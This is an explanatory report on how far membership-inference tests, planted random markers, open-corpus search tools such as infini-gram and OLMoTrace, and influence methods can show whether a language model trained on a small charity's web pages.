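Researchers can check a membership test only on texts they know were or weren't used in training. Most developers don't publish their corpora, so early studies sorted texts by date. WikiMIA, a widely used collection, treated Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as used and pages from after the start of 2023 as unused.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that this comparison was flawed. They built classifiers that did not use a language model. One, based only on which words a page contained, identified 94.7 per cent of the older pages at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, while the best published membership test identified 43.2 per cent. Even a rule based only on the latest date mentioned in the text identified 52.3 per cent.

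Their classifiers beat the best published results on all eight collections they examined. In one, the used and unused scientific papers were only a month apart. But OpenAI released GPT-4 and a large conference had its deadline in the second month, so papers from that month were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of the conference's template.

Maini and colleagues replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia text that the tested models had not trained on, and kept the newer pages. The models had trained on neither group, but Min-K% still separated the two with an AUC of about 0.7 because it was detecting the age of the text.

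Tests do much worse when the two groups of texts are alike. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used versions of the open Pythia models saved part-way through training, and compared texts the models had already processed with texts they would process later. Pythia's developers had shuffled the training texts, so the two groups did not differ systematically. For models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, six published tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

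In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models. They matched used and unused texts on quality, date and vocabulary where they could, and tried 18 tests, the best of which had an average AUC of 0.68. Much of that success came from curated mathematics problems. On pretraining data, which includes ordinary web pages like the trust's, the compression test averaged only 0.59. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, more than the gap between the best average score and guessing.

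### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

Poor test results could mean that training leaves no trace of a document, or that the tests miss it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by controlling which documents a model trained on.

The researchers repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. This stage follows pretraining and uses 50 billion tokens. Beforehand, they assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. The inserted documents replaced 0.135 per cent of the tokens,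 and the rest of the data stayed in its original order.

The Allen Institute had already released the model from the original run, which had the same starting point and the same data order. That model served as a twin: it had the same training without the inserted documents. The researchers calculated

gain = L under the new model − L under the twin

for both documents in each pair, then subtracted the unused document's gain from the used one's.

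Their main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the used document appeared once and neither document had been in the earlier training data. They checked the second condition by searching the earlier data for shared passages of 40 words or more. On average, the used document gained 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner, so a single exposure made each token about 2 per cent more probable. The used document had the larger gain in 85.4 per cent of pairs.

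The trace is rarely clear enough to identify one document. With the twin as the reference model, the test had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8 per cent of used documents at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. An unused page can easily gain more probability than a used one. The unused partners also gained 0.0243 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0286, probably because the model had trained on similar documents. An extra 0.0221 nats per token is therefore not decisive evidence of use, even though it makes a 400-token page like the trust's about 7,000 times more probable as a whole.

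Suppose an investigator runs this test on 1,000 documents, of which a developer used 100. The expected results are:

used documents flagged: 100 × 3.8 per cent ≈ 4

unused documents flagged: 900 × 1 per cent = 9

Even when a test's false-positive rate is only 1 per cent, the probability that a flag is correct depends on how many of the tested documents the developer used. If the developer used 100 of 1,000 documents, a test that detects 4 per cent of used documents would flag 13, nine of them wrongly, and miss 96 of the 100. If the developer used only two of the 1,000, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

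Banaei and colleagues improved the test by allowing for the noise in each document's score, which raised the share of used documents it caught to 8.8 per cent. Also setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the share to 31.4 per cent. Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With separate thresholds but no noise adjustment, the test caught 52 per cent of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5 per cent of full scientific papers. The trust's short pages might therefore be easier to detect than a long annual report, but only for a tester with a very good reference model and a supply of similar unused pages.

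### Why a collection is easier than a document

Random variation matters less when a tester averages over several documents. For matched pairs, the number needed depends on d, the average effect divided by its standard deviation across pairs:

d = 0.0221 ÷ 0.0309 ≈ 0.71

pairs needed ≈ (2.49 ÷ d)² ≈ 12.3

Thirteen pairs are therefore enough to give an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of detecting that the model trained on the collection. The constant 2.49 also limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent.

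No outsider would have the exact twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried references that someone else might be able to get.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Used documents caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8 per cent | 13 |
| A run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7 per cent | 14 |
| The released model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3 per cent | 87 |
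| None (the test with the highest AUC) | 0.566 | 1.6 per cent | Not reported |

The second reference is nearly as good as the twin, but building one requires the developer's data and enough computing power to repeat the training. Outsiders can do this for a few open models but not for commercial ones.

The comparison documents matter as much as the reference model. Scientific papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token, almost twice the effect of training on a particular paper, because the inserted documents included so many other papers. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9 per cent of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Adding more papers would not correct this error. A charity that compared its own pages with news articles could make the same mistake if the model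 had trained heavily on other charities' websites.

### Repetition and later training

Repetition made documents much easier to detect. In the scientific papers, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the test detected 6 per cent of papers with one copy, 14 per cent with two, 41 per cent with four and 79 per cent with eight. The higher figures are rough, because only about 100 pairs were available at each level. A press release that dozens of sites reprinted may therefore be detectable when an ordinary web page is not, although deduplication would remove many of the copies.

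The trace also faded as training continued. For documents inserted during the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, at most 21 per cent of the initial effect remained at the end. Later documents left a smaller initial trace, because the learning rate fell steadily, but that trace had less time to fade. These two differences almost cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model, though this might not hold with a different learning-rate schedule.

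Banaei and colleagues then put both models through OLMo 2's official post-training, which turns a model into a chatbot. This did not erase the evidence of earlier training. The average effect kept 89 per cent of its size, though the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. But document-level effects before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so a page that was detectable before it may not be detectable afterwards.

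These results come from one small model, and the insertions came near the end of its training. A large commercial model would usually go through far more training after seeing a page in its pretraining data, which could make it forget more of the page, though a larger model might also retain more. The experiment cannot show which effect matters more.

### Tests that use only the chatbot's replies

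Most commercial chatbots don't give users token probabilities. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compared four tests that need only the model's replies, using six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. One test hides a name in a passage and asks the model to fill it in. Another asks the model to tell the original passage from three paraphrases. A third gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks how closely its continuation matches the rest.

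The researchers devised the fourth test, familiarity ranking. The model receives a document's title and three passages in random order: one from the document, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated passage. It must rank them by how likely they are to appear in the document. If it puts the original first, the paraphrase second and the unrelated passage last, the test counts the document as used.

None of the tests worked reliably. AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 for familiarity ranking and were close to 0.5, or chance level, for the other tests. In the ranking test's best result, GPT-4o gave the right order for 45.9 per cent of the scientific papers that the researchers treated as used and 32.3 per cent of those they treated as unused. A random order would be right one time in six, so the model was often working out the answer from the title. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original from among paraphrases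 for 91.8 per cent of the papers treated as used and 82.3 per cent of those treated as unused. As models get better at reasoning, success on such tests is weaker evidence of memory.

Janicki and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they assumed that the models had trained on papers and Wikipedia articles from late 2020 but not on versions from late 2024 and 2025. The newer texts appeared after the models' cutoffs, so it is fairly safe to assume that the models hadn't trained on them. The assumption that the models had trained on each older text is a guess, and any wrong guesses would lower the scores. But if half of the older texts had been missing from the training data, a perfect test would still have had an AUC of 0.75, so wrong guesses alone probably don't explain results near 0.5.

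The researchers found a clearer difference when they hid every name in a passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled in 45.8 per cent of the names in the older papers and 36.2 per cent in the newer ones. They regard this as their strongest evidence of memorisation. However, the same difference would also appear if names in recent research were harder to guess, and this problem with dates misled the early studies too.

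Researchers have reported better results with other output-only tests. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) had models continue a passage many times and measured how much of the original wording the continuations reproduced. Their test had an AUC of 0.64 on WikiMIA for one version of GPT-3.5, though they acknowledge that collection's flaw. They also found newer models such as GPT-4o harder to test.

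In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could fill in hidden words, and hid only words that were hard to guess from context, such as a minor character's name. About 82 per cent of the book passages this test flagged for GPT-4 came from popular books that the model had probably memorised, compared with 57 per cent for a test that asked the model to continue a passage. The method relies on memorisation, though, and a model is unlikely to have memorised a charity's web page that it processed once.

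### When a model completes a document word for word

If a chatbot receives the first half of the trust's "about" page and produces the second half exactly, the page was not necessarily in its training corpus. A long, unusual passage is very unlikely to appear by chance, but *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can reproduce text exactly without having been explicitly trained on it.

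Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 training passages of 50 tokens each for which the model could produce the second half exactly from the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 per cent of them.

In every case the researchers looked up, the training data still contained nearly identical text, which might have differed by a comma or a line break. They then deleted anything that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages and retrained the model. It completed only about 1 per cent of the passages, and many of these were predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals.

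They also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts that several finished models had almost certainly never trained on, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, for example by replacing every second token with a random one. After training on these versions, some models could complete the original text exactly, even though no version contained a long stretch of it.

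Whether a text counts as being "in" a corpus depends on how a match is defined. Developers often use overlap rules. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI counted a shared stretch of 50 characters as a match when it checked GPT-4's training data against test questions, and Meta counted eight shared tokens for Llama 3. Under Meta's rule, the stock phrase "is a registered charity in England and Wales" could be enough to count the trust's page as used. If the rule required the whole page to match, one changed telephone number could make it count as unused.

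Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of the field, distinguish between tests for a short sequence, a whole document and a dataset, and note that overlap between web pages makes a simple yes-or-no answer misleading. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original wording. If a funder rewrote the trust's page for its own website and a model trained only on that version, the corpus contained the trust's information but not its document.

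A failed completion is weak evidence too. Ravichander and colleagues prompted models with openings from 100 articles that the New York Times had used as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. By May 2024, the models no longer reproduced the articles exactly, although the newspaper had shown near-exact copies in 2023. The researchers suggest that further post-training or an output filter caused the change.

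### Why these tests cannot prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that no membership test of ordinary documents can prove that a commercial model trained on them. To make a convincing accusation, an organisation must show that its test would rarely flag the document if the developer had not used it. The relevant false-positive rate is

P(test flags the document | model trained on everything except that document)

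Measuring a document's effect on a model would require retraining the model without it, probably many times, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. The OLMo 2 experiment got close to this only because the developer had published everything the researchers needed.

Zhang and colleagues examine three substitutes. The first measures how often the test flags texts written after the model's cutoff. It fails because newer texts differ in other ways. The second compares texts from just before and just after the cutoff. This reduces the differences but works only for documents from that short period, and the developer may have collected a particular website long before the cutoff.

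The third compares a published document with versions that the author never published. The researchers object that publishing a document changes what other people write, so a model can give the published version a higher probability without having trained on it. In their hypothetical example, J. K. Rowling picked the hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely. A model that had never trained on the books would still give the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles all mention Harry Potter.

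This argument is strongest for famous works. Few people write about the Tarn Valley Water Trust's web pages, so publishing them changes little else on the web. But the trust couldn't calculate the size of that change, and a developer could use that uncertainty to dispute the result.

### Planted markers

A random marker avoids the problem, because the organisation knows the odds in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a meaningless string to a page, such as a random nine-digit number. The trust could generate 1,000 such numbers, choose one at random, publish it and keep the other 999 secret. After a new model came out, a tester would rank all 1,000 by how probable the model found them. If the model had not trained on the published number, then

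P(published number ranks in the top k) ≤ k ÷ 1,000

If the documents were not used, the chance of a top-ten rank would therefore be at most 1 per cent. This bound holds for any model and any training data, because the trust made the random choice itself. It also holds for any ranking method that treats all 1,000 numbers alike, so the tester could in principle use a chatbot's replies instead of token probabilities.

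The bound limits false alarms, but the test can still miss documents that were used. In the OLMo 2 experiment, synthetic documents, including random tokens, showed a larger average effect than real text, but their scores varied so much that the AUC was only 0.645. Repeating the number on all six pages of the trust's website should help, although the developer's software might still remove it, especially if the trust hid it from human visitors. If another website copied the page and its number, a positive result would show that the number had reached the model, but not which site it came from.

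Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence, one of which is a watermark. Software randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and rewrites a text to favour the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. They report that the method can work when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark, but even that is far more than almost any organisation supplies to a large corpus.

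The other is a long, unpredictable passage that the model reproduces exactly. If the tester tries only a few prompts and an enormous number of continuations would be plausible, coincidence is not a reasonable explanation. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with that argument, but they limit the conclusion. Such a passage shows that the model trained on the text in some form, perhaps a near copy or several fragments, but not that the developer used the organisation's own page.

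### What an organisation with many pages can establish

An organisation with thousands of pages has a better chance than the trust, because it can test them as a collection. Maini and colleagues call this dataset inference. The organisation supplies texts that it suspects a developer used, along with private texts of the same kind that it has never published. The tester splits both groups in half and runs many membership tests on the first halves to learn which combination of tests best separates the two groups. The tester then applies that combination to the second halves and checks whether the groups' scores differ by more than chance would produce.

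The researchers tested the method on Pythia models, whose training data is public. It detected every part of the corpus they tried and raised no false alarms when they compared unused texts with each other. It needed about 1,000 passages. The researchers set the significance threshold at 10 per cent, which is lenient for a legal accusation.

Finding suitable private texts is harder than finding enough pages. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that authors rarely keep such texts, that small differences between the two groups of texts can cause false accusations, and that texts disclosed for a test could end up in later training data. It proposes generating the comparison texts with a model, but these may also differ from real ones. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that needs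 only the model's output, but the tester must be able to fine-tune the model and have texts it certainly never trained on.

An organisation could prepare for future models by copying the design of the OLMo 2 experiment. For example, a national rivers charity that plans to publish case studies of its projects could write them in closely matched pairs, flip a coin to decide which of each pair to publish, and hold back the other until the test is over. If the OLMo 2 figures carried over to the new model, the charity would need 87 pairs if it had a reference model like the one released from before OLMo 2's mid-training. Without a reference model, it would need more than 200 pairs, because the AUC of 0.566 implies an effect size (d) of roughly 0.17. If the developer had used only half of the published case studies, the average effect would halve and the charity would need about four times as many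 pairs.

A positive result would be good evidence that the model had learned from the published case studies or from pages that quoted them. It would not show which case studies the developer had used, how many times each appeared, or whether they came from the charity's website. A negative result would not rule out that the developer had used them, because even a test with 80 per cent power misses one in five cases where the documents were used.

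The Tarn Valley Water Trust could not run a convincing collection test because its website has only six public pages and it has no private texts to compare them with. A test of its "about" page alone would probably miss the page even if the developer had used it. The trust's most practical option is to add a random number to its website, but this would provide no evidence about models trained before the trust added it.

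## What can be learned when the training data is open to search?

Developers have published the training corpora of a few existing models, and anyone can search them for the Tarn Valley Water Trust's name. For these models, the trust needs no random number or statistical test.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases the training data for its Olmo models, along with the code, the logs and copies of each model saved during training. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) report that Google engineers used these materials to train the smaller Olmo 3 model again from scratch, and that the new model matched the original on tests that used text kept out of training. The match suggests that Ai2 left nothing important out of the release.

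### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for each search takes too long. When He and colleagues looked up 100 names in Dolma, using an index cut the search time from 20 hours to 20 minutes.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a kind of index known as a suffix array. The software takes every position in the corpus and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the six words "the river trust and the river", the sorted list is:

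| Position | Text from that position to the end |
|---|---|
| 4 | and the river |
| 6 | river |
| 2 | river trust and the river |
| 5 | the river |
| 1 | the river trust and the river |
| 3 | trust and the river |

Entries that begin with the same phrase are now next to each other. "The river" begins two neighbouring entries, so it occurs twice, at positions 5 and 1. The software finds the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the list, much as a reader finds a word in a paper dictionary. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 halvings.

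The index covers 5 trillion tokens from four open corpora. In one of these, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, the software took less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase's occurrences, however long or common the phrase was. It finds only exact matches, so it misses a phrase if the page has one extra comma in it.

### From a chatbot's reply back to the corpus

A user who has a model's reply may want to know which documents contain the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds them in five steps:

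1. The software finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines extracts that come from the same document.
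5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the reply, and marks the most relevant ones in stronger colours.

In the second step, the software measures how distinctive a stretch of text is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and it ranks the smallest product highest. Four words that each make up 1 per cent of the corpus give 10⁻⁸, while two names that each make up one token in a million give 10⁻¹², so "Miriam Holt" would rank above a longer string of common words.

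For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. In a test on 98 conversations, the replies averaged 458 tokens and the search took about 4.5 seconds. The user sees each match in context, usually with the address of the original web page.

Many of the matches are not very informative. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate the documents, it judged the top document relevant in 63 per cent of conversations, and judged 55 per cent of the top five documents relevant. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of the reply or as evidence that the reply is true.

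Suppose an Olmo model writes that the Tarn Valley Water Trust "works with landowners and volunteers to improve water quality". OLMoTrace might find those words on the website of a river charity in another county. The model could have learned the phrase from that page, from one of many similar pages, or from text that expresses the same idea in other words. If the model gives the trust's founding year as 2007, its reply could exactly match the misprinted newspaper story.

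The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For extracts longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. Each changed name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many documents shared. Rewording has the same effect on prose. If a model writes "Holt founded the charity in 2009", the longest match with "Miriam Holt set up the trust in 2009" is "in 2009".

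### Counting documents about the trust

The number of documents the trust found about itself in an open corpus would depend on how it searched. The figures in this table are invented.

| Search | Documents found | About the trust |
|---|---|---|
| The exact name, "Tarn Valley Water Trust" | 12 | 9 |
| Also misspellings and different capitals | 13 | 10 |
| Also "TVWT" | 40 | 12 |
| Also "Miriam Holt" and the weirs the trust removed | 46 | 15 |

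Three of the first 12 documents concern an irrigation body in New Zealand with the same name. Adding the abbreviation to the search finds 27 more, but 25 are about a water-tank valve with the product code TVWT. The last search finds a parish newsletter that thanks "the small charity that took out the old mill weir" without naming it. Somebody has to think of the right words to find such a page, so the count of 15 is a minimum.

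Some of the 15 documents are copies. The newspaper story appears on two sites, and several directories repeat the regulator's entry. If the trust counts each text once, nine remain. Four of those are lists of grants that give only the trust's name and an amount, so only five contain anything about its work. The trust could truthfully report 46, 15, nine or five documents, depending on what it meant by "about us".

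None of these figures shows how often the model processed the text. Developers may repeat some pages in training, so the trust would also have to check the training mix. Counting mentions instead of documents would give another number, because one page can name the trust many times.

*LMEnt* found that searching English Wikipedia for a subject by name worked less well overall when alternative names were added. It also labelled the people, places and organisations mentioned throughout the encyclopedia, so that "Buffalo" was marked as the city in one sentence and as the Buffalo Bills football team in another. Searching by label found more correct passages than searching by name for between 66 and 80 per cent of the 1,000 subjects tested. At the largest number of results examined, 27 per cent of passages from the broadest name search were about the right subject, compared with 84 per cent for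 an exact search on the main name and more than 97 per cent for a search by label.

Labelling takes a lot of computation, though. Eight powerful AI chips took five days to label a corpus 0.09 per cent of the size of OLMo 2's. At the same speed, they would need about 15 years to label OLMo 2's. For a small charity, reading 46 documents is much easier.

### Where false statements come from

An open corpus can also help explain a model's errors. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected false statements from 14 models and searched open corpora for possible sources. They sorted the errors into three types.

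| Type | What the corpus contains | Example for the trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | The corpus gives 2009, but the model answers 1998 |
| B | A false statement, or a true one that misleads out of context | The corpus contains the misprint, and the model answers 2007 |
| C | Neither | The corpus names no treasurer, but the model supplies a name |

An error can belong to both A and B, because a corpus may contain the right year and the misprint.

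In one test, the researchers asked models to write Python programs, which often import ready-made packages of code. They checked every imported name against the main public index of Python packages. Llama 3 70B used 29 different names that were not in the index. Meta has not published the model's training data, so the researchers searched C4 as a stand-in and found 21 of the 29 names, or 72 per cent. An OLMo model used 73 names that were not in the index, and the researchers found 28 of them, or 38 per cent, in the model's own training corpus.

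The researchers read some of the matching documents to find out why the names were there. Some names referred to files inside one programmer's own project, some to parts of a larger package, and others to packages no longer in use. The test also counted some real names as false, such as "rest_framework", which programmers use to import a package that the index lists as "djangorestframework". Finding a name in the corpus doesn't prove that the model copied it from there, especially when the name is as easy to guess as "my_class".

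Invented meetings between historical figures gave a very different result. The researchers asked models about "the famous meeting" between pairs such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. This wording suggested that the meeting took place. They took 100 false accounts from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Even a document that named both people might not have described a meeting, so the corpora probably contained no source for most of these stories.

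Researchers examined 500 errors from each of six models in which the model gave the wrong college for a US senator. The correct college was often in the corpus, including for the Llama models, though the researchers again used C4 as a stand-in for the Llama training data. A wrong answer about the trust is therefore poor evidence that the training data lacked the correct one.

### Which documents changed the answer?

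Text searches find documents that resemble an answer, while influence methods estimate which documents made the model more likely to give it. Retraining the model without a document would measure its effect directly. The OLMo 2 twin experiment did something similar for thousands of documents at once, but nobody can retrain a large model separately for each of billions of documents.

Influence methods estimate the effect from gradients, which training also uses to adjust the weights. They compare the document's gradient, which has one number for each weight, with the answer's:

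influence ≈ (answer's gradient) × H⁻¹ × (document's gradient)

Leaving out H⁻¹ for now, suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (−2, 1) for the document and (−3, 0) for the answer. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives (−2 × −3) + (1 × 0) = 6. The positive result means that training on the document would make the answer more likely. A document with the gradient (1, 4) would give −3, so training on it would make the answer less likely.

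The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method uses an approximation.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a method of this kind, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its training corpus, C4, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the gradients still filled 87 terabytes. For each of about 5,400 facts, they compared the ten passages that TrackStar ranked highest with the ten best matches from a keyword search. To do this, they gave the trained model one extra training step on each passage and measured how much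 the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5 per cent | 0.83 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5 per cent | 2.11 percentage points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had more effect on the answer. In a separate test, Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90 points.

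Some influential passages supported the answer indirectly. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have been guessing an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. Other results made no apparent sense. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

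Part of this mismatch comes from the methods. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, an attribution method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10 per cent. Keyword search still worked well, because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

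Yu and colleagues traced the problem to the way these methods score a document. The usual loss gives a token a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. If the model has learned "Holt" and p is 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size without it, so the token that states the fact has little effect on the score. Averaging over the whole document reduces that effect further. They removed the factor 1 − p and scored each document only by its most influential tokens. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

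A better method would not remove the mismatch entirely, because documents that don't state a fact can still help a model learn it. *Rewriting History* (2025) tested this by changing the training data. Removing the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, reduced learning, while removing every mention of the people or places concerned stopped it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a similar pattern when they trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that linked the two names in a fact. They looked at facts a model learned only when those sentences were present. Of the ten sentences one influence method ranked highest for each fact, 19 per cent contained both names and 66 per cent only one. The sentences with one name may have taught the model something useful, such as which cities are common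 answers, but the method could also have ranked them too highly.

Keyword search is not always the best way to find the source of a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025) altered the facts in the training data so that word overlap no longer identified the right documents, and influence methods then did better than keyword search. The trust's name is so distinctive, though, that keyword search would probably work better for finding pages about it.

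If an Olmo model names Miriam Holt as the trust's founder, the trust may want both kinds of search. A text search could show that the corpus contained the trust's "about" page. An influence method would estimate which pages most affected the model's answer, and it might rank a page about another river charity higher because the model learned from it how people describe founders. Researchers can check such estimates by retraining, which takes the least compute with small open models. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes five such models that Ai2 released in November, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

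Tracing a behaviour to particular examples is easier in post-training, where there is far less data. OLMo 2 32B had 1.7 million post-training documents, compared with 3.1 billion in pretraining. Ai2 reports that the company Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples.

### What Common Crawl can show about closed models

The trust can't search the training data of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but it can check whether its pages reached Common Crawl, which publishes an index of addresses for each crawl. If the trust enters its domain, the index lists every capture with its address and date, whether the request succeeded, and a code calculated from the content, which is the same only when two captures have identical content. The trust can also download a capture to see what the crawler collected.

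Suppose the trust searches the indexes for the past five years. Its "about" page appears in 14 crawls with three different codes, so Common Crawl holds three versions. The contact page appears twice, and the photographs page does not appear at all. The oldest version of the "about" page names a director who has since left, which might explain why some models still name that person.

A capture proves only that the page was available to developers who used that crawl. Olmo 3's developers used about one in 80 of the web documents they started with. The "about" page's own chance of being used may have been different, because many of the discarded documents were repeat captures or were not in English. If nothing on the page had changed, the developers would have kept at most one of its 14 captures. Filters for length or quality could have removed that one too, and a commercial developer's filters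 are usually secret.

The address index also can't find the trust's text on other people's websites. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to search the full text of three crawls from early 2025 and two open training corpora, 46 terabytes in total. The trust could search for "Miriam Holt set up the trust" and find the sentence in a funder's report or on a copied page, whatever its address.

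Open corpora can also show how typical filters treat a page. If the "about" page was in the raw crawls and was kept in several open corpora built from them, a commercial developer that used the same crawls is more likely to have kept it too. The trust could not reliably estimate that likelihood without knowing the developer's filters. If the trust's pages are missing from Common Crawl, a developer may still have collected them with its own crawler, or obtained the two stories about the trust by licensing the local newspaper's archive.
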